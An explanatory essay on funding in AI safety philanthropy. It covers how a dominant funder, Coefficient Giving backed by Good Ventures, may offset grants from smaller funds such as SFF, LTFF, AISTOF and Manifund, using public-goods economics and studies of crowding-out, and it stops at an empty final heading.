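# How a dominant AI safety funder and small independent funds offset each other's grants

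## Who pays for AI safety work, and what are fungibility and crowding-out?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies and governments pay for some of it. Charitable donors pay for much of the rest, and most of the charitable money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures relies on a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, to find and assess its grants. Several much smaller funds also support AI safety, often giving to the same recipients. When a small fund supports a project, Good Ventures may give that project less, more, or the same amount as it had planned, and this response determines what the small fund's money achieves.

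### One gift of $100,000

Suppose a research group has $600,000 for next year from various donors and could spend $1.4 million well. The missing $800,000 is its *room for more funding*, the further money an organization could use well. A large funder has studied the group and is about to give it $600,000. A small fund then gives $100,000. The large funder might react in any of these ways:

| Reaction of the large funder | Its grant | The group's budget | Offset rate |
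|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts its grant by $100,000 | $500,000 | $1,200,000 | 1 |
| Cuts its grant by $40,000 | $560,000 | $1,260,000 | 0.4 |
| Does not react | $600,000 | $1,300,000 | 0 |
| Adds $100,000 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 | −1 |

This kind of cut is called an *offset*, or "funging" in grantmakers' slang. The *offset rate* is how many dollars the large funder cuts from its grant for each dollar the small fund gives. If the small fund gives *s* and the rate is *r*, the group gains (1 − *r*) × *s*, and the large funder has *r* × *s* left over for other purposes. At a rate of 1, the group has the same $1.2 million it would have had anyway, and the small fund has in effect paid for something else. At a rate of −1, the group gains $200,000, but half comes out of the large funder's budget, so another project may go unfunded.

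Offsets are possible because money is *fungible*, meaning that a grant for one purpose frees other money for a different purpose. This happens within a single organization too. If the small fund pays for computing that the group would have bought anyway, the gift in effect pays for something else, such as salaries or rent. *Crowding-out* is the wider term for cases where one funder's giving lowers what any other funder gives to the same recipient. *Crowding-in* is the opposite, for example when other donors decide a new group is worth considering because it has received its first grant.

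Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out that money is less fungible in policy work than in, say, service delivery, because a policy group's sources of money affect its standing. A right-of-center think tank benefits from having recognizably right-of-center donors, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones. If a small fund is the kind of donor such a group lacks, a $100,000 grant from the fund leaves the group somewhat better off even if Good Ventures fully offsets it by giving $100,000 less, because the group's budget is the same but its donors suit its work better.

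Every funder has a *funding bar*, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it still makes a grant. Its *marginal grant* is the one it would add if it had slightly more money, or drop if it had slightly less. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes its traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that it should move money between its funds until an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of them. On that logic, the $100,000 freed by a full offset pays for a marginal grant somewhere in Coefficient's portfolio. Berger adds that many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its bar. If a small fund backs a group of that quality and Coefficient fully offsets the grant, the small fund's money has in effect paid for a grant at the bar.

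Funders can also decide in advance how they will respond to other donors. Under *splitting*, the large funder commits to pay a fixed share of a funding gap, whatever others give that year. If it promises to cover three quarters of the group's $800,000 gap, it pays $600,000 regardless of the small fund's gift.

A *budget-share limit* is a funder's or grantee's wish that one source supply no more than a certain share of the organization's budget. With a limit of one half, the large funder can add up to $600,000 to the $600,000 from other donors. The small fund's gift raises that maximum to $700,000, and the extra $100,000 is an *implicit match*. According to Coefficient, many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from a single source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. A lower limit makes the match smaller. The charity evaluator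 GiveWell (2017) reports that Coefficient and Good Ventures capped their support for its operations at 20% of its operating expenses. Under that cap, each extra dollar of spending that others fund allows the two to give only 25 cents more.

If the large funder had turned the group down, there would be no grant to cut, and the group would keep the whole gift. A *backstop* is a fund that pays for worthwhile projects the large funder has rejected or cannot support.

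### The funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organization in June 2017. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, and older writing on AI safety uses that name or "OP". It makes grants in about a dozen causes, including AI safety, which it has supported since 2015. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the name changed mainly because many outsiders treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, while the organization was increasingly working with other donors. Some journalists had also mistaken it for part of OpenAI, according to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025).

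Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019. SFF runs its grant rounds using a method called the *S-Process*. Outside evaluators rate how valuable more money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding, the funder says how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and an algorithm turns these priorities into proposed grants. In the 2025 round, SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants, well above the $10–20 million it had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About 86% of that money went to AI, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

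The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good. It pooled gifts from many donors and made small grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, often to individuals and new organizations. It closed in August 2026. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, announced in 2023, is a spin-off from the LTFF. It takes no open applications, and its one sizeable public commitment is about $2 million to a joint funding round in 2026. These details, and most of those below on the small funds, come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

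JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has several donors and about one full-time employee, and has made more than 150 grants. In its 2025 call for more funders, Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants and said it was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that work independently.

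Manifund is a funding platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023. Applicants post their proposals in public, and "regrantors", people with a budget to give away, choose among them. Small funds sometimes support a project before a larger funder does. For example, two Manifund regrantors gave $38,000 to ChinaTalk, an outlet that covers China and technology, when it was a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year. According to *Regranting in 2026*, this was ChinaTalk's first outside funding, and Coefficient was among its later supporters.

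### How large is the large funder?

Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In 2025, the year it became Coefficient Giving, it gave $157 million across more than 200 grants. Over its whole life, from 2017 to 2026, the LTFF made over 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. Coefficient's technical AI safety program therefore spent about four and a half times as much in 2025 as the LTFF spent in nine years. The program's average grant that year was somewhat under $785,000, compared with about $43,000 for the LTFF.

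Published totals for Coefficient Giving's AI work differ because they cover different parts of it, and technical research is only one part. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives a combined total for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and support for people entering the field). By that measure, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, ten times the LTFF's lifetime total.

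Manifund's digest, last updated on 1 November 2026, is the best recent source on each funder's share of the field. Its 2025 figures add up to $566 million, and the percentages below are shares of that total. Among the funders listed, Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Share of listed total | Expected in 2026 |
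|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million |
| AISTOF | about $15 million | 3% | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1% | $8 million |
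| LTFF (from August 2026 its successor, the Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2 million | 0.2% | $4 million |

The total covers only philanthropy. It excludes what governments spend and what AI companies spend on their own safety research, so Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending is smaller than 72%. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because, for example, AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund.

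Even as a share of philanthropy, 72% may be too high. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that supports work on global catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that $85 million lowers the share to 67%. The 2025 column also omits some donors. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, spent over $30 million in its first 18 months but has no entry for 2025.

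Coefficient also estimated that philanthropy for climate mitigation, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security that year, when Coefficient's own giving was much lower, so a list that totals $566 million for 2025 has probably missed a fair amount. However, Coefficient does not publish every grant, so its own giving may be undercounted too. The evidence fits a Coefficient share of around two thirds better than any more exact figure, and no other funder has a share close to that.

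Coefficient's share of the listed total would fall to about 54% under the figures expected for 2026, even though its giving would more than double. Much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund lists the foundation as giving nothing in 2025 and expects it to give $250 million in 2026.

### Who owns the money, who advises, who decides?

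Most of what people call Coefficient's money belongs to Good Ventures. The foundation has given away more than $5 billion and has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation held there with Tuna. Coefficient says that for most of its history it served as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

Good Ventures makes the final decision about its own grants, and it sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient considers outstanding. Coefficient gives certain conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of a possible poor fit for Good Ventures. When Good Ventures won't fund a project, the offset rate on a small fund's gift to it is zero, even if Coefficient rates the project highly.

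Coefficient also advises donors who have no connection with Good Ventures. By October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Across all its causes it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same fraction held in AI safety, which is uncertain, Good Ventures would have supplied a little under 60% of Manifund's listed total. Donors who follow Coefficient's advice add money to the field without adding an independent judgment about which grants to make.

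At SFF, evaluators recommend grants and donors fund them. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round. Twelve evaluators advised him, and he could adjust the amounts at the end. In 2026 Moskovitz joined the main round as a second funder, with $29.03 million beside Tallinn's $34.10 million. Nearly half of that round came from one of the two people behind Good Ventures, although SFF's evaluators, not Coefficient, recommended the grants. A group that receives money from both SFF and Coefficient is now assessed by two sets of evaluators, but most of its money may come from one donor.

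The research organization FAR.AI is a real example of a recipient with this kind of mixed funding. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others. SFF recommended $919,000, about 3% of that sum, but $719,000 of its recommendation depended on FAR.AI finding matching donations elsewhere. We can't work out the offset rate from the list of funders because we would also need to know what Coefficient would have given if SFF had given nothing.

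In the smaller pooled funds, the people who choose the grants do not own the money. Donors to the LTFF left the choice of grants to its managers. On Manifund, each regrantor decides alone, so the platform has no single policy toward the large funder. Manifund's records show that four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. One of them, who gave $50,000, took other funders' likely decisions into account, explaining that Lightcone "tends to have a harder time getting funding from the usual suspects".

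## When does a large funder's choice cancel a small fund's grant?

A large funder cancels a small fund's grant when the large funder has a certain total budget in mind for the recipient and doesn't care who supplies it. Economists worked through this case in the 1980s as part of the theory of *public goods*, which benefit everyone who values them, whoever paid. AI safety research mostly fits this description, because a funder that wants a research result gets it even if another funder paid for all the work.

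### The neutrality theorem

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, imagined people who divide their income between their own consumption and gifts toward a single public good. He showed that if income moves from one giver to another, total giving doesn't change. The person who gained income gives exactly that much more, the person who lost it gives exactly that much less, and both consume what they did before. This result, the *neutrality theorem*, holds even when the givers have different tastes and would give away different fractions of any extra income.

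For a funder, "consumption" means everything else it could spend its money on. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Each giver weighs a dollar of giving against a dollar of consumption. At given prices, this settles how much a giver consumes once we know the total that everyone gives, *G*. Call this amount *c*(*G*). It can be a different function for each giver.
2. Each giver's income equals *c*(*G*) plus that giver's own gift.
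3. Add up these equations for all the givers. The gifts sum to *G*, so total income equals *G* plus the sum of everyone's *c*(*G*).
4. Individual incomes have now dropped out. *G* depends only on total income, which a transfer between givers leaves alone.
5. Since *G* is the same as before, so is each giver's consumption. Any gain or loss of income must therefore go entirely into the gift.

Suppose a large funder has $1.2 million and a small fund has $900,000. Each wants a research group's total budget to equal the amount the funder itself has left for other purposes. Both get what they want only if the large funder gives $500,000 and the small fund gives $200,000, which leaves the group and each funder with $700,000. If the large funder had started with $100,000 less and the small fund with $100,000 more, the large funder would give $400,000, the small fund would give $300,000, and the group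 would still have $700,000.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalized the theorem in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. They proved that under very weak assumptions there is always exactly one equilibrium, a set of gifts that no donor would want to change given what the others are giving. They also found that a small transfer among contributors doesn't change the total, but a large one can, by making somebody stop contributing. In the review *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020), Faias, Moreno-García and Myles put the limit for a neutral transfer at the point where a donor loses as much as it was giving. If $300,000 moves from the small fund to the large funder in the example above, the small fund stops giving, the large funder gives $750,000, and the group gains $50,000.

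The theorem is about transfers of income. A small fund's grant is slightly different because it doesn't make the large funder poorer, but the same model covers it. In Faias and colleagues' version, the total that a donor wants to see depends on the donor's own wealth plus whatever others give. The large funder therefore reacts to someone else's $100,000 gift to a group as if it had become $100,000 richer. The group's total funding rises by the part of that sum the large funder would have given it, and the large funder cuts its own grant by the rest. So the offset rate equals 1 minus the share of an extra dollar that the large funder would give to this group.

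In the example, that share is one half. If the small fund receives $150,000 from a new donor, it raises its gift by $100,000 and the large funder cuts its own by $50,000, so the offset rate is 0.5. But a funder with hundreds of grantees would put very little of an extra dollar into any one of them. If it put in half a cent, the offset rate would be 0.995. The basic model therefore predicts an almost complete offset for a funder as broad as Coefficient Giving.

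### What happens when the assumptions fail?

The prediction that a large funder's choice will cancel a small fund's grant assumes that both funders care only about a group's total budget, both give to that group, and each knows what the other gives. Real funders often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

**Caring only about the total.** Field studies of ordinary donors usually find that crowding-out is well short of complete. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, explained this by *warm glow*, the satisfaction people get from giving itself. In the basic model, a donor cares about its own consumption and the total the charity receives. In Andreoni's model, the donor also values its own gift separately from what it adds to the total. Another person's dollar adds to the total but doesn't give the donor a warm glow, so the donor cuts its gift by less than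 a dollar. A donor that cared only about its own giving would not react to other people's gifts, so its offset rate would be 0.

Andreoni also concluded that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises total giving. Here "more altruistic" means caring more about the total and less about the warm glow of giving.

A foundation doesn't feel a warm glow, but it may still care about its own share because it wants credit for a successful group, wants a say in what the group does, or has promised a certain sum. These motives all lower the offset rate. In *Are Charities in Competition?*, the economist David Reinstein warns against taking either model as a description of real donors. He points out that people respond to charity ratings and to how deserving a recipient seems, though someone who cared only about their own sacrifice would have no reason to. I think the models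 are most useful here as two ends of a scale. A professional funder that compares budgets and asks what each extra dollar would achieve is closer to the pure-altruist end than most individual donors.

**Giving to the same recipient.** A large funder can cut its grant to a recipient by at most the amount it had planned to give, which may be nothing. If it had planned $40,000 and the small fund gives $100,000, the offset rate is at most 0.4, even if the large funder doesn't care who pays.

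If the large funder has already signed its grant agreement, or never hears about the small fund's gift, it won't react that year. But uncertainty doesn't always lower the offset. The economists Barbieri and Malueg studied donors who don't know each other's incomes and found that crowding-out can be less than, equal to, or more than one-for-one.

Donors can also misallocate money when they don't know each other's plans. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, describes two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000 well. If both donors pick a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that they pick the same one, which then gets more than it can use while the other gets nothing. If two donors instead share a favorite charity but have different second choices, each may give to its second choice because it expects the other to fund the favorite, which may then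 get nothing.

The order of decisions also matters. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) surveys the same model, including the case where one donor commits first. Suppose the earlier funders, with $1.2 million and $900,000, each try to maximize the group's budget multiplied by their own remaining money. This produces the rule used above, that the two sums should be equal. If the small fund can commit first and knows how the large funder will respond, its best choice is to give nothing. The large funder then gives $600,000. The group has $100,000 less than when the funders decided at the same time, but the small fund keeps its whole $900,000 and is better off by its own measure.

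### What is the small fund's dollar worth?

Suppose other donors have given a group $400,000, and a large funder plans to give it another $400,000. A small fund then adds $100,000. The offset rate depends on the rule that the large funder follows:

- **It tops the group up to a target.** It wants the group to have $800,000, so it now gives $300,000. The offset rate is 1.
- **Its grant is fixed.** It gives $400,000 as planned. The offset rate is 0.
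- **It will supply at most 50% of the budget, and that limit is what was holding its grant down.** The group now has $500,000 from others, so the large funder can give $500,000 too. The offset rate is −1.

To compare these outcomes we need to know what the money does in each place. Let *v* be the good that one more dollar does at the group, and let *w* be the good that a dollar does in the large funder's marginal grant. When the small fund gives *s* at an offset rate of *r*, the group's extra money is worth (1 − *r*) × *s* × *v*, and the money that the large funder has left over is worth *r* × *s* × *w*. Add the two and divide by *s*, and each dollar from the small fund is worth:

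(1 − *r*) × *v* + *r* × *w*

The table sets *w*, the value of a dollar spent on the large funder's marginal grant, to 1. A group with *v* = 1.5 is a better use of money than that grant, and a group with *v* = 0.8 is a worse one.

| Large funder's rule | Its grant | *r* | Value per dollar if *v* = 1.5 | Value per dollar if *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top up to $800,000 | $300,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
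| Fixed grant | $400,000 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| At most 50% of the budget | $500,000 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

With a full offset, the small fund's dollar is worth *w*, not zero, because it in effect pays for the large funder's marginal grant. A dollar given to the better group is then worth a third less than it would be with a fixed grant. A dollar given to the worse group is worth more, because the offset moves the money to a better use than the one the small fund chose.

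People who estimate the effects of grants don't always make this distinction. In a comment on GiveWell's *The Fungibility Question* (2024), a post about how its grants affect other funders, a reader described a program with a 20% chance of being funded by someone else. The reader asked whether GiveWell values what the other funder would do with the money instead or treats that money as wasted. If *v* = 1.5 and *w* = 1, a 20% chance of a full offset makes a dollar worth 1.4 on average. Treating the displaced money as wasted would lower this to 1.2. GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model has a separate sheet for the value of "counterfactual spending by other actors", which is what *w* stands for here.

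The value of *w* depends on whose money it is. In *Revisiting Leverage* (2018), GiveWell says it counted only half the value of the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets, and none of the cost to the drug companies that donated them, because it thought these resources would probably have done less good otherwise. A large AI safety funder is already looking for good ways to spend its money, so the same reasoning doesn't apply.

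This is why a match is worth less than it seems. At *r* = −1 the group receives $200,000, and at *v* = 1.5 that does $300,000 worth of good. But half of the $200,000 came from the large funder, which would otherwise have spent it on grants worth 1.0 per dollar. Subtracting that $100,000 of good leaves $200,000, or 2.0 for each dollar the small fund gave. The figure would be 3.0 if the matching money would otherwise have been wasted. At *v* = 0.8 the match does harm, lowering the value of the small fund's dollar from 0.8 to 0.6, because it draws in money that would have done more good elsewhere.

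It can also be hard to tell a match from an offset. If two funders each put $100,000 into a project, either might say its grant brought in the other's. GiveWell suggests that a donor in this position ask whether the other funder would have paid the whole cost alone. If so, the donor's gift saved the other funder $100,000, and the offset rate was 1.

We can also write the value of the dollar as *v* − *r* × (*v* − *w*), so the offset rate matters only when the group and the large funder's marginal grant differ in value. If *v* is 1.5 and *w* is 1, each 0.1 increase in the offset rate lowers the dollar's value by 0.05. If the fund could instead support a neglected project worth 1.2 per dollar, with no risk of an offset, it should choose that project when it expects the group's offset rate to be above 0.6.

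The formula is hard to use in practice, partly because nobody knows *r* exactly. GiveWell has to make a decision, so it uses a best guess, such as 20%, and publishes a range around it. It lists funging as a major source of uncertainty for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives preventive medicine to young children. Another difficulty is that *r* and *v* probably rise together. A large funder with good judgment is most likely to support the best groups itself, so a small fund that applies an average offset rate to its best grants will overestimate what they achieve.

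The two funders may also disagree about *w*, the value per dollar of the large funder's marginal grant. The small fund should use its own estimate. If that estimate is 0.3, a full offset makes each dollar the small fund grants worth only 0.3. Small funds that reject the large funder's priorities therefore stand to lose more from offsets than those that share them.

### Where can the offset happen?

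Each offset discussed so far has been a cut in one grant to one group. A funder that looks only for such cuts will miss other kinds of offset.

The simplest case occurs within a single project. Two funders consider the same proposal, say a $200,000 study, and one reduces its contribution when the other commits. Both can see this happen if they share their plans.

**Across an organization's budget.** Even if the large funder doesn't change its grant, the group may shift its own money to other uses, as in the earlier case where a gift for computing in effect paid for salaries. The same formula applies, where *v* is the value of a dollar to the project the small fund chose and *w* is the value of a dollar to the group's next priority. The small fund loses little from this shift if it likes everything the group does.

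**Across a field.** The large funder can respond to a gift to one group by changing what it gives to another. Warr noted that his proof doesn't extend directly to several public goods, because adding up the budgets removes as many unknowns as equations when there is one public good, but more unknowns than equations when there are two or more. Later work found that neutrality can survive if some donors link the causes. Faias and colleagues describe one such case, from work by Cornes and Itaya, that applies easily to funders.

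Suppose one small fund supports only group A, another supports only group B, and a large funder supports both. A donor who usually gives $50,000 to the first fund switches to the second. The first fund now gives A $50,000 less, and the second gives B $50,000 more. The large funder responds by moving $50,000 of its own money from B to A. Both groups end up with the same budgets they would have had if the donor hadn't switched. The large funder can do this only while it is giving B at least $50,000 that it can move.

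Neutrality doesn't mean the result is good. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, show that donors who decide separately typically provide too little in total and the wrong mix of public goods.

In a model of how gifts displace one another, the charity adviser Founders Pledge treats funders who agree about what works as a single funder with one budget. A gift to a project that the others would have supported is then worth only as much as the group's marginal grant. AI safety funders disagree too much for this to be literally true, but it is a reasonable approximation for two funders with similar views.

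Gifts to one group can also make another group more attractive to donors. Reinstein shows that, in theory, a donation to one charity can raise or lower what a donor gives to a second, depending mainly on how far the first gift satisfies the donor's desire to support the second. For example, if a small fund pays to train researchers, the large funder may find more research groups worth supporting, which would make the field-wide offset rate negative.

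A large funder can cancel a small fund's grant in a later year. Suppose the large funder doesn't react this year, and the group saves the small fund's $100,000. When the group applies for a renewal next year, the large funder sees that it needs $100,000 less and reduces its grant by that amount. The offset rate is 0 in the first year but 1 over both years together. The group benefits from having a larger reserve in the meantime, but its total income over the two years is the same as it would have been without the small fund's grant.

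Splitting may not prevent this, even though the large funder promises to ignore what others give that year. Carl Shulman, in *Annual 'Splitting' of Funding Gaps Can Be Partial Funging* (2016), pointed out that the offset can return if an unfilled gap carries over into the next year. Say the large funder pays half of an $800,000 gap and the small fund gives $100,000. The gap that carries over is $300,000 instead of $400,000, so the large funder pays $150,000 the next year instead of $200,000, saving $50,000. If nobody else gives and the whole remaining gap keeps carrying over, it saves $25,000 the year after that, then $12,500, and so on, until its total savings nearly equal the small fund's $100,000 grant. If only half of each unfilled gap carries over, the total saving is about $33,000.

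### Why does earmarking often fail?

A small fund that worries about offsets may *earmark* its grant, meaning it requires the group to spend the money on a particular project. But the group can still change how it spends its other money.

Suppose the group with the $800,000 budget had planned to spend $150,000 of general funds on a training program, and the small fund then gives it $100,000 earmarked for that program. The group can spend the grant on training, as the agreement requires, and move $100,000 of its own money from the program to salaries. The program still has $150,000, and the group can accurately report to the small fund that it spent the grant on training.

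An earmark has more effect when it is larger than what the group would have spent on the project. If the group had planned to spend only $60,000 on training, a $100,000 earmark forces it to spend at least $40,000 more on training. But if the large funder wants the group to have $800,000 in total, it cuts its general grant by $100,000, so the earmark changes how the group spends its money without increasing the total. Training now has $100,000 instead of $60,000, and everything else the group does has $700,000 instead of $740,000.

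The small fund could ask the group to promise that its grant will add to existing spending on the project. That works only if both sides know what the group would have spent otherwise, but the group has some reason to understate that amount. The promise works better for a project with a separate budget that the group has already decided it can't afford. Even then, it doesn't bind the large funder, which can still cut its grant to the group or give less to a similar project elsewhere.

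## How much crowding-out has been observed?

Economists have measured crowding-out many times, mostly by studying how private donors react when a government funds a charity. Their estimates range from almost complete crowding-out to some crowding-in. There appears to be no comparable measurement for AI safety, where the direct evidence is a few accounts by grant recipients.

### Government grants and fundraising

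Comparing the grants and donations that charities receive can hide crowding-out. A hurricane leads both governments and private donors to give more to relief charities, so grants and donations rise together even if each grant discourages some donations. Economists therefore look for something that changes a charity's government grants without otherwise affecting its donations. In 1998 Abigail Payne used the total that governments paid to individuals in each US state. This raised her estimate of crowding-out from zero to around 50%.

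*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) analyzes the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 US charities, most of which provided social services, housing or food. Each extra $1,000 in government grants lowered private donations by $727, mainly because the charities spent less on fundraising, which had been bringing in over $5 for each dollar spent.

| Effect of an extra $1,000 grant | Change for the charity |
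|---|---|
| The grant itself | +$1,000 |
| Donations lost because the charity did less fundraising | −$772 |
| Donors' own reaction to the grant | +$45 |
| Fundraising costs saved | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

The share of crowding-out explained by donors' own reactions depends on which charities the sample includes. When Andreoni and Payne excluded some types of organization, that share was up to 30%. They also left out charities that reported fundraising costs in only one year, and they note that this had a dramatic effect on the results.

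Charities cut back on fundraising that pays well partly because most of them set a target for the year and more or less stop raising money when they reach it, as Andreoni explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Watchdog groups also mark charities down for high fundraising costs.

The same thing could happen in AI safety without any decision by the large funder. If a research group receives $100,000 from a small fund and then asks the large funder for $100,000 less, its budget is the same as if the offset rate were 1.

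### When a grant brings in other money

Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found much less crowding-out among charities that applied for UK National Lottery grants. They studied 5,071 applications made between 2002 and 2005 to a program for projects that needed at least £60,000. Most of the projects were new activities.

Assessors scored every application, but the committees that awarded the grants did not have to follow the scores. Two charities with similar scores could get different decisions, for example because one faced more competition at its committee meeting. The economists could therefore compare grant recipients with rejected applicants of similar quality. On average, a grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20% in the years after the decision.

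The table shows how much total income rose for each £1 of grant, including the grant itself. A figure of £1 means income from other sources did not change, and a lower figure means crowding-out.

| Charity's annual income | Applications compared | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000–£100,000 | All | £0.88 | £1.01 |
| £10,000–£100,000 | Similar scores, same meeting | £0.87 | £0.97 |
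| £100,000–£1 million | All | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| £100,000–£1 million | Similar scores, same meeting | £0.48 | £1.11 |

The results for the smallest charities in the table are all consistent with no crowding-out. For the middle group, the £0.48 is evidence of crowding-out in the first three years, while the £1.64 suggests crowding-in over five years but is only weakly significant. For charities with incomes above £1 million, the study found no clear effect on income, but their grants were small compared with their budgets, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Charities that received grants also seemed more likely to survive.

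A grant can attract other money by signaling to less informed donors that a charity is good. In Andreoni's NBER summary, Canadians who gave directly to charities gave more when those charities received government grants, which fits this explanation. Heutel's *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* also found strong evidence that US government grants attract donations. The link was stronger for younger charities, which the public knows less about.

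A grant can also pay the fixed costs of starting a project. If a laboratory is useless until it has all its equipment, nobody wants to be the only donor. Fundraisers for large building projects often collect about 30% of the money from a few major donors before announcing the campaign. List and Lucking-Reiley confirmed the value of such *seed money* in a field experiment during a university fundraising campaign. Andreoni and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Huck and Rasul as support for crowding-in.

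Coefficient Giving probably learns less from another funder's grant than an ordinary donor would, because it investigates groups itself. But a small fund's first grant could still matter to it by paying for early work that Coefficient can assess, as may have happened with ChinaTalk.

### Why do laboratory and field results differ?

Estimates of crowding-out depend heavily on the study's method. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, reviewed earlier research and found that about two thirds of the estimates showed crowding-out and one third showed crowding-in. An extra $1 of government support lowered private donations by an average of $0.64 in experiments, but raised them by an average of $0.06 in studies of real-world data.

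A typical experiment gives each participant a small sum to divide between themselves and a public good. The experimenters make part of the contribution compulsory, like a tax, and measure how far voluntary gifts fall. The results are fairly consistent, with a 95% confidence interval of $0.58 to $0.70 for the average fall for each compulsory dollar. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking explain in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that such experiments usually involve few donors and draw attention to the compulsory contribution, both of which strengthen crowding-out. Real donors often know little about how much government money a charity receives.

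IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews newer research and likewise finds hardly any evidence outside the laboratory that government spending displaces a large part of private giving. In one of the newer studies, lottery revenue that US states used to fund education reduced private donations to education by 8%.

Like the participants in these experiments, AI safety funders are few and often know what the others have given. But a participant who gives less keeps the money, while a foundation that gives less to one group usually gives more to another. This probably makes a foundation more willing to offset, because it gives up nothing it wants for itself. The field average of $0.06 in crowding-in is therefore a poor guide to what Coefficient will do, and the laboratory average is not reliable either.

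Estimates of how much a gift to one charity reduces gifts to another, which matter for offsets across a field, also differ between the laboratory and outside it. In *Are charities in competition?*, Reinstein reports about 50% crowding-out in his own laboratory experiment, with stronger effects between similar charities. Outside the laboratory, a second collection at Catholic Mass raised $7,695 and lowered the first collection by $1,708, or 22% of what the second raised. A study of donors who responded to disaster appeals found no lasting fall in their gifts to other charities. Reinstein also found signs in survey data that large donors shift money between causes more than small donors do. He suggests that large donors plan their giving across charities, while small donors tend to respond to whoever asks. Professional funders are more like his large donors.

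### How do institutions react to other donors?

Most of this research is about how small donors react to one large funder. For AI safety, the more important question is how the large funder reacts to a small one. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking say there is little research on how foundations, businesses, households and governments affect one another's giving.

The closest evidence on foundations comes from Canada. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) used data on more than 13,000 charities. Unlike US tax returns, the data separate gifts by individuals from gifts by institutions. Each extra dollar of government money was associated with a drop of close to a dollar in other giving, roughly 30 cents of it from foundations and other charities. These institutions may have given less partly because charities submitted fewer applications. Andreoni and Payne suggest that foundations did not treat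 the government grants as a sign of quality because they were already better informed than individual donors.

Two lines of research examine how the larger funder reacts. Studies of US higher education found that state governments cut subsidies to universities that received more private donations. One explanation is that the donations let politicians move tax money to purposes that win more votes. Heutel tested for the same reaction across US nonprofits and estimated that private donations crowded out government grants, but the estimates were not statistically significant.

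In the UK lottery study, charities that won grants and charities that didn't had similar income growth before the decision. Andreoni and colleagues infer that the Community Fund, which awarded the grants, was not responding to what other grantmakers had done in earlier years. This evidence only concerns which charities received a grant, so the Fund could still have adjusted the size of its grants. Its committees also used a formal scoring system, whereas a funder that negotiates a budget with each grantee has more opportunity to reduce its grant to account for money from other sources.

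### A dispute over $200,000

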